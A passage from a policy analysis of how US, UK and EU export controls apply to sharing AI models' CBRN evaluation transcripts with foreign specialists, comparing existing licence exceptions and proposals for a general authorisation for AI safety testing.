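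Part 740 has two other provisions with an obvious resemblance to safety testing. One allows companies to send unfinished "beta" software abroad for testing before public release. Testers must sign a statement that they will use it only for testing, and must return or destroy it within 30 days of the end of the test. The exporter doesn't have to report the testers' identities, except for some encryption software. But the provision covers the software, and the problem for a CBRN evaluator is the information the software produces. Testers also can't export any "direct product" of the software, which might make it difficult to share an evaluation report.

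The other provision lets American universities release technology to their full-time regular employees. The ITAR have a matching exemption. A university laboratory that tests models might therefore be able to share technology with a foreign employee without the licence an AI company would need. Part-time staff, outside contractors and students who aren't employees wouldn't qualify.

### Canada, Britain and Australia

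The ITAR's best-known country exemptions are for US allies. Canada has had one for decades. Britain and Australia received theirs as part of AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States, formed in September 2021. Congress changed the law in December 2023, and the State Department (2024) implemented the change in August 2024. For qualifying transfers, a company needs no licence or other approval to export military items and technical data or to provide defence services.

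Before any transfers could begin under the exemption, Australia and Britain had to have controls "comparable" to the ITAR (Walker-Munro, 2024, *A missed opportunity*). Australia rewrote its law to meet this test. Recipients in both countries must also be on a list of authorised users.

The AUKUS partners named AI as one of the fields in which they wanted to share advanced military technology. Yet the exemption would not let a London specialist read a transcript about a pathogen altered for use as a weapon, because the ITAR's tables of exclusions from these exemptions include biological agents. The table for Canada also excludes the chemical warfare agents in Category XIV. National Law Review warned that the AUKUS proposal would also stop applying above certain contract values, but a test transcript would fall far below them.

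The exclusion probably exists because the exemptions are meant to speed up trade in weapons that the allies build together, and treaties forbid all the allies to build chemical or biological weapons. Defence companies therefore had no commercial reason to ask for those entries to be exempted. AI evaluators now have a reason to want this, but they were not an obvious group for officials to consider when drawing up the tables.

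BIS made a parallel change for Britain and Australia in April 2024. Its *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States* (2024) removed several licence requirements based on national security, regional stability and missile technology, because both countries had similar systems for protecting technology. It kept the strictest chemical and biological requirements, which also apply to Canada, and those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law firm Wiley's *DDTC and BIS Ease Export Controls for Australia and the United Kingdom* says the two countries are now treated nearly the same as Canada.

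BIS expected to receive about 1,800 fewer applications a year and estimated that this would save 882 hours, or just under half an hour per application. The estimate covers only filing time, not the wait for an answer, which is what AI developers complain about.

### The 2024 general licence for foreign staff

The closest precedent for OpenAI's request concerns quantum computers. On 6 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) imposed new controls on quantum and semiconductor technology. For the quantum technology, it limited the deemed-export requirement to staff who were nationals of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The same rule included a general licence that let companies share the technology with those nationals as well.

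BIS's reason was a shortage of people. It said that more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States went to temporary residents, and that losing staff from these countries would be "devastating" for progress in the field. AI developers make the same argument about CBRN specialists, but BIS had figures for where the experts came from.

The licence has four main conditions:

- The person must not be subject to a separate ban under the EAR's end-user rules.
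- The employer must report to BIS every year, with the kind of information that a deemed-export application would contain.
- The employer must tell BIS within 30 days if the person leaves.
- BIS can require a licence for any individual whose access worries it.

An employer that omits or falsifies information in a report violates the EAR. BIS therefore gets much the same details as it would from an application, but the employee can start work first. BIS got no such reports under the October 2022 exemption for chip technology that the Commerce Department's inspector general criticised.

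BIS issued a narrower general licence for an advanced transistor design, covering staff and contractors from the same countries only if they already had their jobs on 6 September 2024. BIS argued that companies already protect such information because it is valuable to them, by vetting employees, limiting access and using non-disclosure agreements. AI developers could make the same argument about their evaluation records.

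Berkeley Lab, which has to apply these rules, tells its scientists to check whether their technology is on the list and to screen partners against the government's lists of restricted parties. BIS doesn't seem to have published the number of people that companies have reported, or whether it has ever cut off anyone's access. Without that information, there is no public evidence on whether the licence has led to a leak.

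BIS also left the general licence open to revision. It asked companies how many people, including outside consultants, would need licences without it, and what share of the workforce those people made up. Nobody has published such numbers for CBRN testing, and a developer that wanted the same treatment could start by collecting them.

The quantum licence has two weaknesses as a precedent for CBRN work. It softened a control that BIS was introducing the same day, whereas an authorisation for CBRN testing would loosen controls that many countries have applied for decades. CBRN information could also cause harm sooner. Someone who takes quantum technology back to their home country probably still needs a well-funded laboratory and years of work to benefit from it, so BIS has time to react to an annual report. A small group might be able to use a production method for a pathogen at once, and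 several evaluations could begin and end before BIS received the first report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used a similar arrangement more recently. In November 2026 it required licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the US that file certain reports. The current administration is therefore willing to accept reports in place of licences, at least from companies it trusts.

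### Exception ACE and security research

Exception ACE, for "authorized cybersecurity exports", came from a dispute much like the present one. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control "intrusion software" and related tools. BIS proposed US rules in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Security researchers objected that they share details of software flaws across borders every day, and that they would need licences to warn a foreign company that its product was unsafe.

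The United States then went back to the other governments, which agreed in 2017 to exclude vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from some of the controls. BIS published ACE in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, almost seven years after the first proposal.

ACE covers both deemed and ordinary exports, without a licence application. It excludes a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and restricts transfers to government users in a longer list of countries. It also excludes anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that the item will affect a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The encryption exception in Part 740 applies the same test to some hacking tools.

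This last condition is the most useful part for CBRN testing, because it distinguishes a tester from an attacker by a fact that the tester and the system's owner can both document. Penetration testers carry a letter from the system's owner. A CBRN tester could carry a similar letter from the model's developer allowing the questions, which would answer the objection that anyone could claim to be testing. But the letter would not prove that the tester would keep the answers safe.

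Vulnerability details become much less dangerous once the software company repairs the flaw. Repairing a model stops it from giving the dangerous answer, but a production method it has already written still works. The case for sharing freely is therefore stronger for vulnerability details than for CBRN transcripts. BIS doesn't seem to have published figures on how often companies use ACE or violate its terms.

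### Technical standards

BIS can move much faster when it sees American companies losing influence. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. American engineers then became unsure what they could say in technical standards meetings that Huawei's engineers also attended. Some companies held back, which risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards.

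In June 2020, 13 months after the listing, BIS allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence. It extended the permission to other listed organisations and some encryption items in 2022, and revised it again in 2024. The work must aim to produce a published standard. The permission covers only less sensitive technology and specified encryption items, so it doesn't cover chemical or biological production methods.

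In this case, the government accepted that a control was defeating its own purpose by keeping Americans out of useful work. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same complaint about biosecurity testing. But BIS could accept Huawei's involvement because the information was not very sensitive and the result would be public anyway. In CBRN testing, the recipients are more trustworthy, but the information is much more dangerous and the results mostly stay secret. There seems to be no public evidence that companies have abused the standards permission.

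### Trusted entities and transfers within a company

In 2007 the Deemed Export Advisory Committee proposed a category of "trusted entities", under which licensing decisions would have depended on the organisation as well as the information. A company or university that volunteered and met certain standards would have received faster treatment, and its staff could have moved between its American and foreign offices without a new licence each time. The committee was responding to employers that had to apply separately for staff who worked together every day.

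BIS turned part of this into a draft rule in October 2008. The proposed exception ICT, for "intra-company transfer", would have let a parent company and the businesses it controlled share approved items and technology among themselves and with their employees. The parent would have had to be based in the United States or another approved country and get BIS's approval in advance by submitting a control plan covering physical and computer security, staff screening, training and self-audits. After approval, it would have had to file annual reports and undergo BIS audits.

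BIS never adopted the rule and doesn't seem to have published a formal explanation. Cost was probably one reason, since companies complained that they would have to build an elaborate compliance system to avoid licences they already knew how to get. Timing was probably another, since a new administration took office in January 2009 and began a much wider reform of export controls. In 2011 BIS introduced STA, which based eligibility on the country instead of the company and needed no advance approval for most items.

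There is no evidence of how ICT would have worked in practice. The largest AI developers could probably meet its conditions more easily than many of the manufacturers that rejected them, because they already log access to their models and restrict who sees dangerous output. ICT could have covered their foreign employees, but not the outside specialists who test their models. An independent evaluator such as METR is not part of any developer's corporate group, so a developer would still have needed a licence to share a transcript with METR's foreign staff.

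## British and EU rules for the same work

Britain and the EU mainly control information that leaves their territory, and neither has a general deemed-export rule like the American one. An AI company in London can therefore normally show a controlled transcript to people of any nationality in its office without a British export licence. If the transcript came from California, though, US law may still restrict who in London can read it. Britain and the EU also have standing authorisations for exports to friendly countries, which seem to cover more parts of a biology test than the American ones do.

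### Location instead of nationality

According to the government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, last updated in March 2021, British export controls generally depend on the recipient's location rather than anyone's nationality, although they also cover some things that UK persons do abroad. An Iranian toxicologist in the London office can read a transcript that the company wrote in Britain, but the company needs a licence if a British colleague opens it on a trip to Kenya, even if he shows it to nobody.

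A British company therefore has to keep track of where people are. Before a video call, it should find out whether anyone will disclose controlled technology and where each recipient will be. Reading a controlled document aloud or sharing it on screen counts as a transfer. Encrypting a file doesn't remove the need for a licence.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) similarly treats sending technology electronically to someone outside the EU, or "making available" technology to them in electronic form, as an export. If a developer in Paris puts controlled transcripts in a folder that its New York office can open, it has probably exported them even if nobody there has opened them. Under the British guidance, a company likewise needs a licence before it saves controlled files where a group overseas can freely open them. The American agencies are more lenient here because they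 don't count theoretical access as a release.

Britain and the EU exclude information in the public domain and basic scientific research from their export controls. The British definition of public domain includes websites, which the ITAR's list omits. A plan to publish isn't enough, and sending an unpublished paper abroad for peer review can require a licence, whereas the EAR exclude a manuscript under journal review. Confidential test results would not meet any of these definitions. Evaluations are also unlikely to count as basic research, because they have a specific practical aim and the exclusion covers only work without one.

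Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so an evaluator in Belfast can send most dual-use technology to Berlin without a licence, whereas an evaluator in London would need one.

### Known or suspected weapons use

Britain controls some transfers of technology within the country. Article 10 of *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) applies when the government has told someone that technology may be for "WMD purposes" (weapons of mass destruction), or when the person is aware that it is. The person must also know, or have been told, that it may be used outside the United Kingdom. Handing a document to a colleague in the same office can then require permission.

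The government's guidance, *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*, goes further than Article 10. It says that people have a legal duty to notify the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), Britain's licensing office, even if they only suspect a WMD-related use. A tester with vague doubts about a colleague might not breach Article 10 by sharing a transcript, but would be wise to stop and call ECJU. The maximum prison sentence for an offence under these controls is ten years.

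A British company also needs a licence to give "technical assistance" abroad for a weapons programme. This includes advice on testing or using something, even if the adviser hands over no documents. Article 12 of *The Export Control Order 2008* separately covers non-electronic transfers abroad for weapons purposes, which, according to *Supplementary Weapons of Mass Destruction End-Use controls*, means face-to-face communication.

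The EU's nearest equivalent to a deemed-export rule is in its definition of technical assistance, which includes advice that someone established in the EU gives to "a resident of a third country temporarily present" there, such as a Brazilian specialist who visits a laboratory in Paris for a month. The test is residence rather than citizenship, and the rule applies in much narrower circumstances than the American one. The adviser needs authorisation if the national authority has warned of a possible weapons use. An adviser who knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether authorisation is needed. Residents of the United States, the United Kingdom and a few other friendly countries are exempt. Member states can extend the rule to advisers who only suspect a weapons use, so requirements may differ between countries such as France and Germany.

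An ordinary CBRN evaluation shouldn't trigger any of these rules, because nobody involved intends to build a weapon. However, both the British and the EU lists of weapons-related uses include "detection" and "identification", which are often defensive. A project that used test results to help detect a biological weapon might therefore need a licence, even if its purpose was protective. A filter that recognises dangerous answers from a chatbot is different, because it detects text and not weapons. An official would probably agree, but a company planning sensitive work should get that confirmed in writing.

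### British open general licences

Britain's general authorisations are called open general export licences. The newest relevant one, the Department for Business and Trade's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), took effect on 25 June 2026. It covers exports to all EU countries, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and several others. According to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual use items* (2026), it combines two older licences, which the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) had not revoked when the article was published.

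An exporter registers online before first using the licence and says where it will keep its records, which it must retain for at least four years from the end of the calendar year of the export. Companies that use open licences for technology can expect an audit. Inspectors ask what the technology was, who sent it, who received it, where and when. An evaluator that already logs access to its transcripts would have most of this information.

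If an audit finds failings, the department can send a warning letter with a deadline, then suspend the company's right to use the licence. During the suspension, the company can still apply for individual licences, which usually last two years. An "open individual" licence, which ECJU also grants on application, usually lasts five.

The licence for dual-use items doesn't apply if the exporter knows of a weapons use. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has grounds to suspect one, unless the exporter has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the suspicion is wrong. ECJU's detailed guidance says companies can't use open general licences at all when the weapons controls apply.

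Britain has a separate open licence for technology, *Open general export licence technology for dual-use items* (2013), which the government last updated in December 2025. It covers information such as designs, formulae and manuals, and has its own conditions and reporting duties. An evaluator should check its lists of items and destinations before using it for anything chemical, biological or nuclear.

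### EU general export authorisations

The EU regulation contains eight general authorisations, numbered EU001 to EU008. Most are for goods such as telecommunications equipment or items going to a trade fair. EU001 is the broadest, and covers exports of nearly everything on the EU's dual-use list to the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, including Liechtenstein.

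An exporter that uses EU001 must notify its national authority within 30 days of the first export, or beforehand if its country requires this. Countries can also require exporters to register, as Ireland's Department of Enterprise does. Registration is automatic and takes at most ten working days. An authority can ban an exporter from using these authorisations if it reasonably suspects that the exporter can't comply, and governments share the names of banned exporters.

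EU007 covers technology and software that a company shares within its own group, in 16 countries including India, Brazil, Israel and South Africa. It resembles exception ICT, which BIS proposed in 2008 and never adopted, but the EU version needs no advance approval of the company's controls. An American AI developer's subsidiary in Dublin could use it to share technology with a sister company in India if:

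- the same parent directly and wholly owns both companies
- the parent guarantees that the Indian company will comply
- both companies use the technology only for commercial product development
- the technology stays under the parent's complete control and nobody outside the group receives it
- the Indian company returns the technology and deletes it when the development work ends

The Dublin company must also register, have an internal compliance programme, give notice 30 days before the first export and report at least once a year.

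Testing a model before release is arguably part of developing a product, so EU007 could help a company's own safety staff, but not outside evaluators. The deletion rule is also awkward, because a safety team may want to compare a new model's answers with old transcripts.

### What the authorisations cover

The EU excludes its most sensitive items from EU001 and EU007 through a list called Section I. The list includes human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms. It also includes all technology in the nuclear category of the dual-use list, but not the technology for producing pathogens, toxins or chemical precursors.

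The EU list, like the American one, has separate entries for materials and technology, so on a literal reading, excluding a listed pathogen from EU001 does not exclude the technology for producing it. The drafters' explicit exclusion of technology for nuclear items supports this reading. A company in Berlin could then use EU001 to send a transcript about producing the pathogen to London, although it would need an individual licence to send the pathogen itself. The American licence exception STA excludes both the pathogen and the technology.

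A careful company would still ask its national authority before relying on this reading, because it is inferred from the wording of a list. An official might argue that the drafters meant the exclusion of pathogens to cover the know-how too.

The June 2026 British licence excludes Section I items for exports from Northern Ireland. For exports from the rest of the UK, it excludes an older list, Annex IIg. The EU's comparison of its old and new regulations shows Section I as the successor to Annex IIg, so the same argument probably applies under the British licence.

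| Authorisation | Pathogen and toxin technology | Chemical precursor technology | Technology in the nuclear category |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 British licence | Apparently covered | Apparently covered | Excluded |
| EU001 | Apparently covered | Apparently covered | Excluded |
| EU006 (chemicals) | Not covered | Not covered; it lists only chemicals | Not covered |
| EU007 (company groups) | Apparently covered | Apparently covered | Excluded |

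None of these covers military technology, which Britain and the EU countries control through separate lists. Those lists would probably cover a transcript about an agent modified for use as a weapon.

If no general authorisation fits, an EU company can apply for an individual or a global licence. A global licence covers a category of items and can name several recipients in several countries, which would suit a developer with a regular group of foreign testers. Both normally last up to two years. Each EU country sets its own processing times.

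### From California to London to Berlin

Suppose a developer in California sends test results to the AI Security Institute in London, which wants a second opinion from a private evaluator in Berlin. The evaluator then consults a colleague in Paris and sends comments back to California. As in the earlier example of four testers, the results contain a mix of pathogen production, the two toxin entries and ITAR data about modified agents.

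| Step | Local law | American law |
|---|---|---|
| California to London | Britain doesn't license the receipt | Export |
| Between colleagues in London | No licence unless a weapons use abroad is known | Possible deemed reexport, depending on nationality |
| London to Berlin | Export from Britain | Reexport to Germany |
| Berlin to Paris | No EU licence for most dual-use technology | Reexport to France |
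| Berlin to California | Export from the EU | Not an export |

For the first step, only the ITAR data clearly needs American approval, since exception GOV may cover the toxin material.

Once the results are in London, British export law doesn't restrict which of the institute's staff can read them, but the American rules on deemed reexports may restrict access by nationality. The institute would therefore have to check each reader's nationality.

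Sending the results to Berlin is the hardest step because two governments control it. Under British guidance, technology brought into the country needs a British licence to leave, even if it is of US origin. The June 2026 British licence may cover the pathogen material, and American law requires no licence to reexport it to Germany, a member of the Australia Group. The British licence may also cover the toxin material, but the institute received that material under an American exception for official government use. A private evaluator in Berlin doesn't qualify for that exception, so somebody would have to apply to BIS.

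The modified-agent data needs DDTC's approval again unless the first authorisation named the evaluator. Under British law, the institute might benefit from Crown immunity, which lets an exporter send government-owned military technology abroad without a licence if the department that owns it provides a letter. The immunity is unlikely to cover a transcript that belongs to a Californian company, and it wouldn't replace the American approval. The guidance describes it only for military technology, so it may not cover the rest of the results.

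The EU generally requires no licence to send the dual-use material between member states, such as from Berlin to Paris, although the contract or other commercial documents must state that the technology is controlled if it leaves the EU. If the results had included sensitive nuclear reactor or enrichment technology, the evaluator would have needed an individual or global licence even within the EU. Military technology may also need a national licence.

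If the evaluator's comments contain controlled technology, sending them to California is an export from the EU, which EU001 may cover. If the evaluator also sends them to a third country, American law could apply to any passages quoted from the transcripts. According to Global Sanctions, the EAR generally apply to a foreign-made item if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for embargoed countries, while any amount of ITAR content is enough. Nobody sells these transcripts, so it's hard to work out how much of a report's value comes from a quoted paragraph. An evaluator can largely avoid the problem by reporting conclusions without quoting the dangerous answers.

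A single authorisation from BIS or DDTC that named all the recipients from the start would remove much of this work, but neither it nor the British licence would replace the other. *Export controls applying to academic research*, the British government's advice to universities, tells researchers to follow the export rules of their partner's country as well.

### Evaluation duties under the EU AI Act

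EU law also encourages the outside testing that American export rules can delay. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to do adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these developers.

The Act itself doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists CBRN risks among those that signatories must assess, and asks them to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. Signatories don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

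An American developer can follow the code without exporting anything if it hires an American evaluator such as METR and all the staff who see controlled material are US persons. A conflict arises if the best evaluator for a particular toxin works in Berlin and the licence won't arrive before release. The developer might then say that it couldn't find anyone qualified, but the Commission might not accept this, because the developer has found someone and only lacks permission to share the results.

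The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the developer sent controlled answers from California to those experts in Brussels, that would be an export under American law, and an EU request wouldn't remove the need for an American licence.

European export law doesn't give such testing special treatment either. The dual-use regulation is three years older than the AI Act, and none of its eight general authorisations mentions AI evaluations. National authorities decide on export licences, while the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A European evaluator that wants to send controlled results abroad should therefore ask its national licensing authority, even if it ran the test to comply with the AI Act.

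## Whether a general authorisation could replace individual licences for CBRN testing

Two public proposals would let foreign specialists work on CBRN tests without individual licences. OpenAI asked for a broad permission in one paragraph of its October 2025 letter. Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues suggested a narrower one with conditions. Neither proposal includes draft rules, so much would depend on the details the agencies would still have to write.

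### The two proposals

Lehane asked BIS and DDTC to grant general authorisations for "exports" and "deemed exports" related to AI safety work in CBRN "and other sensitive domains", or to confirm that companies don't need them. The "other sensitive domains" could include cyberattacks. Either step would let companies do "essential testing and other safety work with vetted personnel" without applying for licences. He didn't say who would do the vetting, what standard they would use, or whether any nationality would be excluded.

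In the letter's next request, Lehane asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity for child-safety testing. He proposed that the testing be strictly contained and that the department's own specialists or a similarly reputable body clear the protocols. He offered no comparable conditions for CBRN work. Elsewhere in the letter, he recommended that new AI regulations include safe harbours tied to recognised standards, accredited assessors and expiry dates. OpenAI could hardly object if BIS included the same terms in a CBRN authorisation.

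Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to start with guidance. It would confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve national security, explain which kind of licence to use, guarantee response times for evaluation licences, and state that the rule against supporting weapons programmes doesn't apply. The agencies would then create a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Only "approved organizations" could use these, for evaluations and for repairing safeguards. The authors suggest four possible conditions:

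- the foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries
- the organisation has biosecurity protocols and screens its staff
- it keeps evaluation records for the government to review
- it undergoes periodic audits

They name no countries and set no screening standard, but their version is still much closer to a workable rule than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's alternative, a confirmation that no authorisation is needed, would leave the agencies with no conditions to enforce. BIS could easily give that confirmation for summary scores and general questions, but it would have to amend its regulations to give it for toxin technology that now requires a licence for every country.

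### What officials and Congress have done

Neither BIS nor DDTC seems to have publicly answered either proposal by early December 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reported in October on a proposed rule that would ease defence export controls. The rule would help CBRN testers only if it covered the biological agents in Category XIV, which the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude.

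In its November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended ten parts of the EAR, including the part on licence exceptions, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention safety testing. The rule took effect on the day of publication and the public had 60 days afterwards to comment, which shows that BIS can act quickly.

The administration has been inconsistent about foreign staff. A week before the June order to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships could include help with "personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), by Khawam and Schnabel. The article also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier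 models, until the industry objected.

The June order came close to such a ban. Commerce then exempted the foreign employees of named "trusted partners", which was something like a general authorisation. But the exemption covered the use of one model, not test records, and Commerce withdrew the order four days later.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in Congress from June 2026, would increase demand for outside testing. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an independent auditor licensed by CAISI and give it sufficient access to company materials, according to Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary lists no export authorisation for this work, so an auditor with British staff could face the same licensing problem as today's evaluators.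 The draft would also have GAO report on federal rules that directly affect AI innovation, which might produce figures on licensing delays.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If that became law, a developer would face worse consequences for missing a danger, and for having to test without a specialist who is waiting for a licence.

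### The argument for a general authorisation

Neither proposal sets out its reasoning step by step, but both seem to need five premises:

1. Some CBRN tests work properly only if the developer shares controlled information with specialists.
2. Some of those specialists are foreign persons.
3. Individual licences delay these tests or lead developers to narrow them.
4. Screening a class of people protects the information as well as reviewing each person does.
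5. Better tests prevent more harm than the extra sharing causes.

Only part of an evaluation involves controlled information, mainly the long conversations about production and weaponisation. A team can't easily split these conversations between foreign question-writers and American readers. Nobody has published a count of how many transcripts from a real CBRN evaluation meet the legal definitions. The share may be small, but it probably includes the answers that matter most when a developer decides whether to release a model.

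The evidence on foreign specialists is thin. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. Many of those researchers will be US persons who need no licence. The figure also covers AI researchers, so it is better evidence about the engineers who repair a model's safeguards than about the toxicologists who judge its answers.

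The narrower proposal, a safe harbour for people from low-risk countries, would presumably exclude Chinese nationals. According to the article, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, took their undergraduate degrees in China. The safe harbour could therefore help with British and Canadian biologists, but much less with the engineering staff.

### Are the existing routes good enough?

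Since BIS takes 62 days on average and a test may last six weeks, a developer that applies late will have to wait. But there is no public example of a licence delaying or narrowing a CBRN evaluation. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) answered the same White House request as OpenAI, on the same day, for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They support biosecurity evaluations by outside evaluators and complain that CAISI's limited capacity is a bottleneck in testing, but they don't ask for any change to export controls. This is only one submission, but they would probably have mentioned licensing if it were their main obstacle.

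The licensing problem is limited but important. Allied specialists need no Commerce licence for most biological material. In the earlier example of four testers and three kinds of material, six of the twelve combinations need no permission today. The other six are the toxins and the modified agents, for the British, Indian and Canadian specialists.

Multi-year licences are a better answer to the complaint about delay, and Bloomfield and colleagues themselves recommend clearer guidance on them. These licences work less well for large panels and short contracts. According to Just Security, each deemed-export application covers a single foreign person. If a third of the 67 experts who graded the Amazon study had been foreign persons reading material that needed a licence, the company might have had to file 22 applications for a few weeks' work.

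The case for replacing licences is therefore strongest for specialists hired at short notice and for the toxin and weaponisation material. A developer can avoid most of the delay for permanent staff from allied countries by planning ahead.

### What "vetted" could mean

"Vetted personnel" could mean anything from people who have sent in a CV to people who have passed a week of background checks. Just Security proposes three levels of vetting. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of the government's lists of restricted people. Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs CBRN evaluations would also go through a "substantive contacts" review, like the one for staff of foreign organisations. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest checks, which companies could adapt from the government's guidelines for security clearances.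 Those guidelines cover foreign influence and financial vulnerability, among other things.

This gives the word a usable meaning, although the idea comes from two of the people who proposed the safe harbour, and no agency has adopted it for AI companies. It also puts more weight on people's contacts and conduct than on their passports, as the Deemed Export Advisory Committee wanted in 2007.

However, an employer has no access to classified intelligence, and in California, where most leading AI companies are based, state law hinders some private checks. An employer there that uses an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for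 foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate.

Government help under NSPM-11 could fix much of this. An intelligence agency could search its own records, keep the details to itself and send the company only a recommendation. This would preserve the most useful part of individual licensing while sparing the company most of the paperwork. Nobody has said how long such a check would take or whether the agencies have the staff for it.

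Without this help, company screening is probably about as good as a licence review when the applicant is a toxicologist with a long public career, since few licence applications get an intelligence check anyway. It is worse at catching the rare person with a hidden connection to a foreign weapons programme, which is the purpose of the intelligence check. The premise that class screening protects as well as individual review is therefore plausible only if the government sees the names.

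### Who decides that a company qualifies?

Under an ordinary licence exception, a company decides for itself whether it meets the conditions. This is reasonable for a manufacturer with an experienced export department, but riskier for an AI developer that may never have applied for a licence and has a release date to meet.

Bloomfield and colleagues partly avoid this by limiting the safe harbour to approved organisations, though they don't say who would approve them. BIS's "validated end-user" programme already lets approved organisations abroad receive certain dual-use items without a licence. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the programme, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS can therefore withdraw approval from organisations it no longer trusts, but an evaluator that lost approval halfway through a test would have to stop work.

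Another option is to require accreditation. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that CAISI write biosecurity standards after public comment, and that an existing government laboratory-accreditation programme approve outside evaluators to certify companies against those standards. They want a government body to do this because they fear that developers would otherwise choose the most lenient certifier. Their proposal concerns liability for biological harm, but BIS could make the same accreditation a condition of an export authorisation. It would need to add standards for storing dangerous transcripts, because an evaluator who tests models well may still store files insecurely.

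BIS would also lose some information if it gave up individual applications. The annual reports it accepts from employers under the quantum licence would come too late for a six-week test. A company could instead send BIS the specialists' names, nationalities and employers before giving them access to the controlled material. If BIS had ten days to object, the specialists could still work with the material for 32 of the 42 days. Officials would have time to check the names against intelligence records, but not for a full review by several departments.

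The condition that companies keep records creates a security risk. Auditors need to see what a foreign specialist read, so the records would include the dangerous answers, and the risk of theft grows the longer a company keeps them. A rule could require companies to keep the access logs for years and store the answers in a single restricted archive. If the government held copies, it would also need to protect them from public-records requests. Lehane asked for such protection for sensitive technical data that companies share with CAISI.

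### Do better tests outweigh the risk of sharing?

If a test finds that a model gives useful help with a weapon, the developer can repair it before millions of people use it. Weighing the risk of a few extra readers against that whole benefit is too generous to the proposals, because developers would usually still test without an authorisation. They can already give everything to US persons. The benefit of an authorisation is therefore whatever foreign specialists would find that US persons would miss or find too late, which depends on how rare the expertise is.

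The risk of sharing a transcript also changes during a test. Withholding it from a British toxicologist does little good if the developer then releases a model with a dangerous fault, because anyone can get the same answer from the model. If the safeguards work, the transcript is more dangerous than the public model because it contains answers the safeguards now block. Sharing is therefore easiest to justify while testers are still looking for faults, and an authorisation could require companies to end each specialist's access once the retest is over.

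A specialist who can judge an answer about a toxin probably knows most of it already, and so would learn less from the test transcript than a non-specialist would. But the specialist is also one of the few people who could use anything new in it. Which of these matters more is hard to judge without seeing the transcripts, and most people who have seen them can't discuss them.

Leaks are a serious objection to a general authorisation, especially after Anthropic's contractors used models without the biological-weapons filters for eleven months. A developer that can't keep track of its contractors shouldn't get broad permission to add more. But individual licences don't protect against an American insider, who doesn't need one. BIS could require everyone on a project that uses the authorisation, including US persons, to go through the same screening and logging. The transcripts might then be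 safer than they are now, even if more foreigners read them.

A company might also use the permission for work that makes models more capable. It could use hard biology questions with expert-approved answers to train a filter, but also to train a model to give better answers. Lehane's phrase "other safety work" doesn't rule this out. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safe harbour that covers only evaluations and mitigations. BIS could be stricter and let foreign staff use the answers to measure a model, detect dangerous output or teach refusals, but not to train a model to give those answers. To enforce this, auditors would have to examine training records as well as access logs.

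The benefit of better tests seems to outweigh the risk when permission is limited to experienced specialists working on a particular test, with logs and a fixed end date. The case is much weaker for a permission that covers anything a company calls safety work.

### Would developers have less reason to prevent controlled answers?

Export controls also give developers a reason to test, because they may be liable for what a public model tells foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues think this risk should make companies more careful, and they want the agencies to strengthen that incentive while making testing easier.

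A permission to share test records wouldn't reduce a developer's liability for a model it has released, so most of the incentive should remain. The confirmation OpenAI requested would put that incentive at greater risk. If BIS announced that a model's answer about a toxin isn't an export when a tester reads it, developers would argue that it isn't one when a customer reads it either. An authorisation wouldn't support that argument, because a company needs permission only for something the rules control.

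A developer could also call a wide early release a "test". Requiring companies to name their testers in advance would make that difficult.

### Four possible designs

The agencies could choose among four approaches or combine them. The table compares how each would work once it was running.

| Design | Speed | Coverage | Oversight | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone | No wait in cases it settles | Unclear cases only | As now | About the same |
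| Fast multi-year licences | One short wait per person | Named people, described material | Officials review each person | Low |
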